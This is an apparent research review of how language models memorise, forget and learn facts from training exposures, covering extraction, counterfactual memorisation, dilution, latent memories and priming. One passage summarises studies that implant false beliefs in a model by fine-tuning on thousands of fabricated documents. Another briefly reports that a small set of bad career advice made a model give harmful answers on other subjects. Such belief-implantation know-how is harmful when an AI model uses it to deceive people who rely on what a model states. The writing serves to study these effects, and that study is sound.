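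Von Arx and Dieudonné counted a 32-token passage as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1% after a 100-token prompt. With left-to-right training, extraction rose quickly at first and then levelled off, much as in the earlier study. With fill-in-the-middle training, it rose more slowly but roughly in a straight line, and was slightly higher at 128 exposures. They suggest that this is because the software cut each copy in a different place, so repeated exposures did not reinforce exactly the same sequence. Extraction was low in both models for excerpts seen only a few times. Across all groups, the left-to-right model could produce about 1% of the passages tested.

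Changing the loss can stop a model from reciting text even after many exposures. *Apertus* (2025), a technical report on two models with 8 and 70 billion weights, found no verbatim memorisation of book excerpts after up to 128 exposures. The developers used the Goldfish loss, which leaves out the same tokens each time a passage appears, so the models never train on the complete wording.

### Why later checkpoints recite more

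How many exposures a model needs to recite a text also depends on when in training it sees the text and on the model's size. Huang and colleagues inserted the same sequences after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of Pythia's training, and the later checkpoints recited longer stretches. The model with 2.8 billion weights recited more after 20 exposures than the one with 160 million did after 40.

Later checkpoints also recited more of the shuffled texts, where a knowledge of English helps much less. This suggests that predicting ordinary text well, and so having less left to learn, is not the only reason a better model recites more. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, removed language entirely by training small models on random strings of 100 ones and zeros. Partway through, they replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy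 fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training, so the models had become better at memorising in general. After the switch, the largest of the simplest models memorised some strings from a single exposure, though a string counted as memorised at 90% accuracy, an easier standard than perfect recitation.

Orhan's results don't show the same advantage. A version of GPT-J trained on only 0.04% as much text as the original did about as well on most tests and recalled some of the nonsense slightly better. Tuning the settings for memory may have hidden a difference that appears under weaker training, but nobody has tested this directly.

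### Which texts a model recites first

Short texts have an advantage because the model has fewer chances to go wrong. Orhan found that the sentences one 7-billion-weight model recalled perfectly after a single exposure were shorter than the rest, but had not been more probable before training. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues found that passages recited despite having few copies tended to be easy to complete. These may be different kinds of success, since a model might complete an easy passage without remembering it.

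Orhan found that models memorise ordinary prose sooner than shuffled text, as did Huang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues got the most recitation from short prompts taken from the beginning of a training sequence, and much less from prompts that began even 64 or 128 tokens later. Von Arx and Dieudonné's models also recited the openings of excerpts far more often than passages chosen at random.

Some texts with five or fewer copies also stay memorised because later training barely affects the model's memory of them. Eichin and colleagues estimated how updates from other training data would affect passages that Pythia could recite. For heavily duplicated passages, these updates tended to undo the memory, so the model needed repeated exposures to keep it. For rare passages, the average effect was close to zero. The estimates come from 32 passages of each kind and leave out momentum, and some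 of the rare passages may have near-copies that the counts missed. A model may also retain traces of a text it cannot recite. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that complex sequences seen only once can resurface after small changes to the weights.

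## How long the effect of a single exposure lasts

Suppose a model gives a text a high probability 50,000 steps after training on it. It may have retained something from the exposure, or it may just have become better at predicting that kind of text. Telling these apart requires knowing how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. If Y is the log probability of the text at some later checkpoint, then

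counterfactual memorisation = Y (after training on the text) − Y (without training on it)

Only one of these two models exists, so researchers have to estimate the other term. Huang and colleagues trained a control model, which requires a second training run. Others train many models with and without the text and average the results, but that measures what a type of model tends to memorise rather than what one particular model retained.

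### An estimate from a single training run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, adapted a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which needs only the checkpoints of one ordinary run. They take a group of sequences that the model trained on at about the same time, and a held-out group that it never trained on. They then measure the average log probability of each group before and after the exposure:

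effect = (trained group after − trained group before) − (held-out group after − held-out group before)

The change in the held-out group shows how much the model improved in general. Here is an example with invented numbers for sequences of about 2,000 tokens:

| | Before the exposure | Soon after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | −5,000 | −4,950 | −4,900 |
| Held-out group | −5,060 | −5,030 | −4,975 |
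| Estimated effect | | 20 | 15 |

Soon after the exposure, the trained group has gained 50 and the held-out group 30, so the exposure accounts for a gain of 20, or about 0.01 per token. Much later, the gains are 100 and 85, so 15 of the 20 remains. The trained sequences were already easier by 60 before the model trained on them, so comparing only the two groups' levels soon after the exposure would have overstated the effect as 80.

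The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups, on average, if it had trained on neither, which economists call parallel trends. One group can still be easier than the other, for example if developers remove duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text. The assumption fails if later training happens to include more text resembling one group than the other. The method also assumes that an exposure has no effect before it happens, which is called no anticipation. This is safe as long as the "before" checkpoint comes before the exposure. The result is an average for the group, so it can't show which sequences the model remembers.

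### What remained in Pythia

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to six Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. They studied the first 95,000 training steps, one epoch of text without near-duplicate documents. Checkpoints were available every 1,000 steps, so they treated all the sequences between consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences.

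Their "instantaneous" effect was therefore measured about 500 steps after an average exposure, well past the peak that Huang and colleagues saw within 100 steps. There was still some effect at that point, and it was stronger early in training, when the learning rate was high. It then faded for about 25,000 steps and levelled off. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing measurable. The pattern in the model with 410 million weights was a good predictor of the pattern in the one with 12 billion.

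By the end of the epoch, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero for many groups. It was largest for the groups the model had seen last, partly because it had had less time to fade. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate also contributes. A high rate would strengthen the effect of each exposure but make later updates overwrite it faster, while the low rate near the end would make the effect weaker but longer-lasting. They did not test this by varying the learning rate.

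Pythia's developers had earlier found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure and statistics. Their own results also depended on the measure: most of the instantaneous effect in the 410-million-weight model disappeared when they replaced log probability with the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly.

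### Dilution

Small effects are easier to study when the experimenter chooses the training texts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained only on web text, and the other on the same web text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some small collections used only 0, 1, 16 and 256. They removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions. The inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

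The same number of copies left a weaker memory in models that trained on more text. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and it appeared on nearly every test. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, so a copy always made up the same share of its batch, but the longer runs included more training on other text between and after the copies. A text with 256 copies came up about every 190 steps in the short run and every 930 steps in the long one. After a single copy, an average of 24,000 steps remained in the short run and 119,000 in the long one. Dilution is therefore probably mostly forgetting, though the longer runs also produced more capable models and spent more steps at a high learning rate.

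Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the training set. Their results show that the amount of other text matters, but they don't show that relative frequency is all that matters. Testing that would require comparing cases with the same relative frequency, such as 16 copies in 100 billion tokens and 80 copies in 500 billion.

The number of copies needed also depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a clear difference in log probability after 4 copies, but in exact recitation only after 16. Given two paraphrases of a sentence, models began to prefer the one they had trained on after about 4 copies. Orhan's models needed only one copy, but their training settings were much more favourable.

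### How visible one copy is at the end of training

Wei and colleagues also tested membership inference, using the texts with zero copies as the unseen ones. The score is the AUC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. The simplest detector uses the loss alone. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, it scored:

| Copies | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU questions, 8B | Book passages, 1B | Biographies, 1B | MMLU questions, 1B |
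|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.504 | 0.557 | 0.524 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.552 | 0.696 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.730 | 0.928 | 0.748 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After one copy, the detector barely beats guessing, and even that small advantage is uncertain. It should score 0.5 on the 8-billion-weight model that never saw the insertions, but on the same one-copy texts it scored 0.522 for book passages, 0.489 for biographies and 0.506 for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. More than half of the apparent effect on book passages may therefore come from chance differences between the texts. A more refined detector, MinK%++, which focuses on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, did slightly better. It scored 0.545, 0.571 and 0.580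 on the three kinds of text, compared with 0.517, 0.500 and 0.510 on the model that had not seen them.

These scores can be converted into rough effect sizes if the losses of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, one copy (an AUC of 0.538) shifted the average biography's loss by about 0.13 standard deviations, 4 copies by 0.55 and 16 copies by 1.8. For MMLU questions, the shifts were 0.10, 0.46 and 1.5. The shift seems to grow almost in proportion to the number of copies, as the first-order formula would suggest. The book passages fit this pattern less well.

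A single copy of a question with its answer can still change a test score. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on PopQA, which covers general knowledge, and on HellaSwag and PIQA, which cover everyday common sense. Accuracy improved little or not at all on questions from the same sets with no copies in the training data, so the models had not just learned the style of the test. In HellaSwag and PIQA, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss. The question's difficulty affects all the options, so it largely cancels out, and a small drop in the correct option's loss can change the answer when the options are close. These models had also trained on a fifth as much text as those in the table, so the memory had less time to fade.

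Training on test questions did not help the models when the format or wording changed. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to, into the training data in one format and then tested the models on the same questions in another. The models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions scored at chance on the originals.

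The results for biographies were more mixed. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens picked out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when given only the person's name. A model of the same size trained on many paraphrases of each biography did better on name-only questions when the number of copies was high. Varied wording can therefore help a model retrieve a fact in a new context, though it helps less with remembering the original text.

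### Early and late insertions

To see how quickly memorization fades, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They inserted all the copies of the texts within a single half or quarter of each model's training. When the copies were all in the first quarter, the tests detected no memorization in the final model. When they were all in the last quarter, the final model had memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread over the whole run.

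Checkpoints from the quarter runs show that the model's memory of texts with 256 copies grew while the copies were arriving, peaked once they stopped and then declined. In the first-quarter run, the model saw such a text about once every 47 steps for 12,000 steps, and the next 36,000 steps of other text undid the effect. In the last quarter the learning rate was at most about a quarter of its peak, so each copy probably had a smaller immediate effect, but little training followed to weaken it.

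This agrees with the Pythia result that text seen late in training has the strongest effect at the end of training. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that memory of a single exposure levels off above zero in all but the smallest model. Lesci and colleagues averaged over thousands of sequences and many starting points, so they may have detected effects too small for the Hubble tests to detect. The level at which forgetting stops may also depend on the learning rate and model size.

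Both groups advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. The advice is reasonable, but the Hubble timing runs all used the smaller model, and larger models retain more. The advice also depends on no copies or near-copies appearing later in training.

### Sequences that seem to come back

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can retain some sequences after a single exposure even when it appears to have forgotten them. They mainly studied the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, at checkpoints between 10,000 and 43,000 steps, and repeated some of the work on Amber, a model with 7 billion. They gave the model 32 tokens of a sequence and compared the 64 tokens it produced next with the original. They scored the match by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn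 one text into the other, so a perfect recitation scores 0.

Most sequences were never memorised. Among the rest, the edit distance fluctuated between checkpoints, but the average showed no trend, and the model regained sequences about as often as it lost them. Duan and colleagues contrast this with the forgetting described in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022), which found that larger models forget less. But a flat average is weak evidence of lasting memory if it consists mostly of sequences the model never learned. The graph also wouldn't show any rapid forgetting before the first checkpoint.

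Their experiment with random weight changes is more informative. They picked sequences whose edit distance was above 50 at 10,000 steps and fell below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, and called these latent memories. They went back to the 10,000-step checkpoint and added a small random number to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.002, similar in size to the changes that training makes. Then they prompted the altered model. They did this 200 times for each sequence and kept the best result.

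Many of the latent sequences reappeared, with edit distances close to those at 19,000 steps. Sequences the model had never recited did not appear, and neither did sequences it had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the latent sequences, but they already had a much lower loss than the others. The model may recite them at some steps and not at others because the correct token is a close second at one or two positions, where a small change to the weights can put it first. In that case, a developer could find many such sequences by measuring their loss, as Duan and colleagues recommend, without altering the weights.

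### Did a single exposure create these memories?

Random weight changes can show that a model is close to reciting a sequence, but not how it got that close. The rare cases that Huang and colleagues read through turned out to be illusory, so each study's findings depend heavily on how it chose and counted its sequences.

| | Duan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sequences came from | Existing training text | Existing training text, and new text inserted by the researchers |
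| What counted as a repeat | A shared run of at least 30 tokens, within the part of training under study | Matches in the training set, followed by reading the rare cases |
| How they excluded easy text | A measure of how well the text compresses | Checking whether an earlier checkpoint could already produce it |

Duan and colleagues used training sets that the developers had deduplicated, and repeated their analysis after removing sequences that shared a run of 30 tokens. Two copies of a notice can still pass this filter if a name or date interrupts the wording often enough. The filter would also miss copies from before the period under study.

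The compression filter removes lists of numbers and repeated phrases by keeping only sequences whose compressed length is more than 0.8 of the original. But it compresses each sequence separately, so it doesn't detect wording that also appears in thousands of other documents. A short copyright notice, for example, can pass the filter because it has little internal repetition.

The published examples suggest this happened. One is an automatic message from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and another is a website's legal disclaimer. The later checkpoints add the stock phrase "or party in question" to the disclaimer, but none produces the original final sentence. One continuation includes the site's name, but the name was already in the prompt.

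*Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a third example: the licence notice of a scientific article, followed by a date. The model produced the standard licence wording at every checkpoint shown. After 10,000 steps it also gave the correct date, 20 April 2020, but after 15,000 steps it gave 26 February, and after 19,000 steps 10 May. The date is the only part of the continuation that the model could not have got from the prompt or from other licence notices. If the model saw the date only once, the example shows a real memory of a single exposure fading while the standard wording survived. The sequence would still look almost perfectly memorised by edit distance, because only the date changed.

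The unseen sequences in the random-weight experiment don't rule out this explanation, because Duan and colleagues did not choose them for being easy to complete. A fairer comparison would use sequences that the model had never seen but could reproduce at some later checkpoint. If random changes to the weights recovered those just as often, the recovery would show only that the model was close to producing the text. The earlier version searched 512,000 sequences for repeats, so even a very small proportion of such cases would provide plenty of examples.

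Huang and colleagues' method of inserting new text would give a clearer answer. Researchers could apply the same random changes to the treatment and control models. If only the treatment model could then recite the new text, the single exposure would be the likely cause. A model with 1 billion weights seems unlikely to recite a long passage, since even the much larger model in the original experiment recited little more than a phrase. It could more plausibly recite a short detail such as a date.

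## How many exposures it takes to learn a fact

Knowing a fact takes more than reciting the sentence that states it. A model that knows the ferry to Corrow leaves at nine should also be able to name the ferry that leaves at nine, and to work out that a passenger who arrives at half past nine has missed it. Naming the ferry from its time reverses the fact, which is especially hard for models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" did not learn that B is A. Training on the ferry sentence makes "nine" more probable after "Corrow" but gives the model no practice at producing "Corrow" after "nine".

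### Invented facts in a real pretraining run

Chang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how a model learns a fact during pretraining. They used GPT-4 to write 120 descriptions like the one of the Martian government, in three groups of 40. The model saw the first group once, the second ten times in the same wording, and the third in ten different wordings. Each description had 15 probes, five each for exact sentences, rewordings and combinations. They ran the experiment on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, at checkpoints that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

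They used two measures. The immediate gain, which they call effectivity, is the rise in a probe's log probability from just before an exposure to the delayed peak that follows. Retention, which they call retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains some time after the last peak:

retention = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

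A single exposure raised the log probability on all three kinds of probe, most for exact sentences, less for reworded ones and least for combinations. The gain began to fade soon after its peak. Each further exposure added to what was left, but by less than the first exposure had.

Repeating the same wording gave larger immediate gains than paraphrasing, even on the reworded and combination probes. But the model forgot repeated wording faster, and by 2,000 steps the two groups had reached similar levels. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones. Chang and colleagues argue that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. In their measurements, though, paraphrases only caught up with duplicates, so any lasting advantage would have to appear after the measurements ended.

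### How fast the gain fades

Retention fell along a roughly straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps. They call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic:

retention ≈ a × log(T / t)

Here t is the number of steps since the last peak, T is the value of t at which the line reaches zero, and a is the decay constant. For the 7-billion-weight model, a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. It was lowest for the combination probes, whose gains were smallest but generally lasted longest.

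Chang and colleagues estimate that the gain reaches zero when log(tokens) is about 11. The logarithm appears to be base 10, which puts that point at 100 billion tokens, or about 24,000 training steps, and fits the gains they could still see after more than a thousand steps. A natural logarithm would put it at 60,000 tokens, a small fraction of the 4 million in one step. A decay constant of 0.25 therefore means that the model loses 25 percentage points of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

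For exact sentences and the middle checkpoint, the fitted lines give these values:

| Steps since the last peak | Retention, same wording (a = 0.25) | Retention, paraphrases (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 79% |
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 7% |

If ten exposures had raised a phrase's log probability by 2, about 0.7 of that would remain after 1,000 steps. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the researchers followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the exposures ended.

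### The learnability threshold

If the gain from one exposure disappears completely before the next, repeated exposures don't build on each other. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest spacing between exposures at which gains can still build up. They suggest that if a fact appears less often than this, it will never become probable enough for the model to produce, however long training lasts. They estimate that the threshold for the 7-billion-weight model is between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the kind of probe and whether the wording varied. At a spacing of 100 billion tokens, a fact would appear about 60 times in a run as long as Olmo 3's.

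A toy calculation shows why spacing could also matter well below the threshold. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain in log probability, and each gain fades separately along the "same wording" line in the table. If the fact appears every 1,000 steps, the total gain levels off at about 3.4 times the gain from one exposure, because old gains then fade as fast as new ones arrive. If it appears every 100 steps, the total levels off at about 28 times. Under these assumptions, more training at the same frequency eventually stops helping, which would fit the dilution that Wei and colleagues found in longer runs.

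The threshold is much less certain than the forgetting over the first thousand steps. Chang and colleagues had to extend their lines more than ten times beyond the data to find where they reach zero, and they warn that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and vary between facts. They also measured only log probabilities, so they did not observe whether the model became able to state any fact. Lesci and colleagues found that the effect of one exposure levelled off above zero in all but the smallest of the Pythia models they studied. If some of the gain is permanent, even widely spaced exposures add up, and the model can still learn rare facts, though slowly.

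Smaller batches seem to lower the threshold sharply when it is measured in tokens, but less so in training steps. When the batch size was cut from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimate for exact sentences at the middle checkpoint fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, or from about 25,000 steps to 11,000. Most of the drop in tokens occurs because each step uses less text when the batch is smaller.

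### Whether more pretraining makes a faster learner

The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but later checkpoints did not gain more than earlier ones. The learning rate had fallen during training, which might have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues retrained all three 7-billion-weight checkpoints at the same constant rate. They again found no increase. The latest checkpoint had seemed to forget repeated wording more slowly than the others, but it no longer did so at the constant rate.

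This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints recite longer passages. The difference may arise partly because later checkpoints start with higher probabilities, but the two studies also cover different parts of training. The last Pythia checkpoint in the recitation experiment had seen about 170 billion tokens, roughly as many as the first OLMo checkpoint. Models may improve at memorising during early pretraining and then stop improving.

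An older experiment supports an early improvement, though it measured retention over many repetitions. In *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), Cao, Tang and colleagues taught models 23 types of fact in turn, such as birthplaces and native languages, and then repeated the cycle. A model with no pretraining forgot most of the facts of one type as soon as it moved on to the next, however often the cycle was repeated. Pretrained models gradually came to retain all the types, and those with longer pretraining did so faster and better. Most of these tests used BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words.

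### Counting exposures to real facts

Researchers had already noticed that models are poor at rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. In a sample checked by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so of 10 such documents, perhaps three or four state the fact.

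Rare facts might also be harder for other reasons. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, most of which the original model already got wrong.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) studied eight small models trained from scratch on Wikipedia. They counted every sentence that named both parts of a fact, then checked which of several completed statements each model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was between 26% and 33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and between 79% and 89% for more frequent facts. Larger models did better on the rare facts but had no consistent advantage on the frequent ones.

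They also fitted a curve relating accuracy to frequency. For their best model, the curve gives an accuracy of 12% with no matching sentences, 19% with one, 34% with ten and 49% with a hundred. One matching sentence is therefore associated with a small improvement on average, and there is no number of sentences at which a fact becomes learned. The count misses sentences that state the fact in other ways, so the true number of exposures is probably higher.

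Invented facts avoid this counting problem. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,048 of them, including one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added differently worded documents about each to the pretraining data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. They then trained models on two languages at once, with up to 1,000 exposures in each. When a small English–Arabic model answered questions in one language, an exposure in the other language counted as only 0.9% of an exposure in the same language. In a model with 7 billion weights, it counted as 5.9%. A translated document therefore hardly counts as another exposure for recalling a fact, even if its gradient points in a similar direction to the original's.

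### How much a model can hold

The number of exposures also affects how many facts a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with up to half a billion weights only on invented biographies. Each gave a person's date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these details at random, so they could use how well a model predicted them to calculate how many bits of information it had stored.

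The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. The details of one person take about 48 bits, so a model with 100 million weights could hold roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2 million after 100. These figures describe a model filled to capacity, so they don't show how many exposures a single fact needs. A model with room to spare may need far fewer.

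When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from text without useful facts, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as models trained without that text. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored less than models that had seen each fact 100 times without the other text. Marking the useful documents with a special token at the start cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a website's name at the top of each of its pages, which lets the model learn which sources are worth remembering.

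Capacity was about the same whether the model saw each biography 1,000 times in the same wording or in a new wording each time. However, Allen-Zhu and Li report from earlier work that models trained on a single wording could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them, so the models needed varied wording to use the information they had stored.

### Repetition or different wordings

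O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared repeated and varied training examples in fine-tuning. One invented fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained on this statement repeatedly in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

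Each answer received a lenient mark, for which stating the fact was enough, and a strict mark, which required the right conclusion. Models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower on the strict mark than on the lenient one, so they often repeated the fact without using it. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 or 4 points. Extending the repetition to 192 training steps did not consistently improve results on the harder questions. Varied prompts that only asked for the fact, with no worked applications, reduced the difference almost as much as the full set of examples.

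The models then learned twenty facts one after another. At the end, those trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, while those trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly. Retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. When they taught one fact and then ten others, accuracy on the first was 8 to 9% if they used repeated statements for the other ten and 44 to 48% if they used varied examples, however they had taught the first.

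A model can also partly retain a fact that it can no longer answer questions about. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, the log probability of that fact's statement typically still kept 69% of its original rise.

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) planted invented facts so that copyright holders could later show that a model had trained on their text. Models memorised the facts better when the planted passages were longer, more numerous and described more varied attributes. The facts survived further pretraining and fine-tuning, and ordinary questions were enough to reveal them.

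### The effect of what a model already knows

A model needs fewer exposures to learn a fact it already partly knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 800 medical terms, each paired with an identifying code. The model learned a pair after an average of 2.9 epochs if it had some latent knowledge of the code before training, and 11.4 if it had none. In the toy case of a token whose odds rise with each exposure, latent knowledge would correspond to starting further up the table.

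*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when models continued pretraining on documents with updated facts, the best predictor of whether they learned a fact was how often its subject had appeared in the original pretraining. In a run of 100 epochs, the model's recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed, even though its loss on the documents kept falling.

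A false statement has to compete with what the model learned before. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 70-billion-weight model believe 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

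"Belief" here means that the model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it under challenge, and shows internal activity that resembles its activity for true statements. After training, the model wrote the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven. It kept its position on most claims through four rounds of argument with another model, and even after a warning that its training had included something false. Belief in the least plausible claims was less robust. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

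Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per claim for one epoch. These numbers are much larger than O'Neill and colleagues' 24 examples, but O'Neill and colleagues used an easier test, because they did not try to argue their models out of what they had learned. They also trained on one example at a time, which gives each example a strong effect on the weights.

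When Slocum and colleagues replaced the 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but was much less likely to apply the claim to related matters. Reusing a smaller set of varied documents for several epochs worked well for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, however, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 with the same amount of training reduced belief from 80% to 50%. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference.

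### Making rote memories usable

Varied wording may make a fact usable, but a model might not need it for every fact. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs, phrased as normal questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested it on the other pairs and on other phrasings of the question.

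The second stage needed very little data. In one test, the model memorised 100 pairs of books and authors over 20 epochs. The researchers then trained it for eight epochs on a single pair in a single wording. It answered every question correctly in that wording, and 76% in wordings it had not trained on. The amount of rote learning mattered more. With 50 pairs in the second stage, accuracy in new wordings was 35% after three epochs of rote learning and 98% after ten.

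The model seems to have learned that the meaningless token stood for a familiar relation, which made all the pairs attached to it usable at once. This did not work when Wu and colleagues had the model memorise the pairs without the token. Across five relations, the model already answered 36% of normally worded questions correctly after rote learning alone, and 50 pairs in one wording raised this to 76%.

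Reversal and combination improved less. After training on some reversed mother-and-child pairs, the model could reverse 26% of the others, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose from 14% to 36%, but only after the full 20 epochs of rote learning, and multiple-choice scores on those questions barely changed. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead, the model reversed them perfectly and combined them correctly 95% of the time.

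## How a few examples change answers and behaviour elsewhere

Training on a text can also change what a model writes about subjects the text never mentions. Sun and colleagues call this priming, the psychological term for how one experience affects the response to a later, related one. After training on their text about joy and vermilion, a model suggested that polluted water can be vermilion. In other experiments, small datasets had broader effects. Reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem doubled a model's score on a standard test, and training on about 300 pieces of bad career advice made another model give harmful answers on other subjects.

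### Measuring priming

Sun and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to write 1,320 texts. Each contained one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain facts to exaggerations, falsehoods and words in random order. Each text had its own training run, and in the main runs it appeared 20 to 40 times, in consecutive batches. The rest of each batch held Wikipedia passages or examples of following instructions.

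Two scores compare the keyword's probability before and after training:

memorisation score = P(keyword after its own text), after training / before training

priming score = average over test prompts of [P(keyword after the prompt), after training / before training]

The test prompts share the keyword's theme, so a model trained on the vermilion text completes sentences about the colour of sand or polluted water. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00001 to 0.001 for one prompt and from 0.0001 to 0.002 for another. The ratios, 100 and 20, average to a priming score of 60, but the model would still write the word at most about twice in a thousand attempts. A high score doesn't always mean a visible error, though Sun and colleagues confirmed that models wrote the keyword more often as its probability rose. Priming was much weaker, but still present, when the prompt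 was about another theme, such as jobs or countries.

### Surprising words spread furthest

Sun and colleagues looked for a measure, taken before training, that would predict how much a text causes priming. They tried eight, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in that text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It also appeared among texts that shared a keyword, so it doesn't arise only because some keywords are rarer.

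The first-order formula explains this only partly. A keyword with a probability of 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.00001 get almost the same push from the first exposure, because the model's errors are 0.9 and nearly 1. But the log probability of the rarer word has to rise by 11.5 to approach certainty, compared with 2.3 for the more common one. The rarer word therefore gets strong pushes over more exposures, and more of their effect might spread to similar prompts. If that is the reason, priming should grow with memorisation. It did in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

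Improbable keywords still caused more priming in further runs that varied the spacing between exposures, from every batch to once every 50 batches. When the text appeared once every 20 batches, the relationship was clear after three exposures. Each exposure was strong, because the text made up an eighth of its batch.

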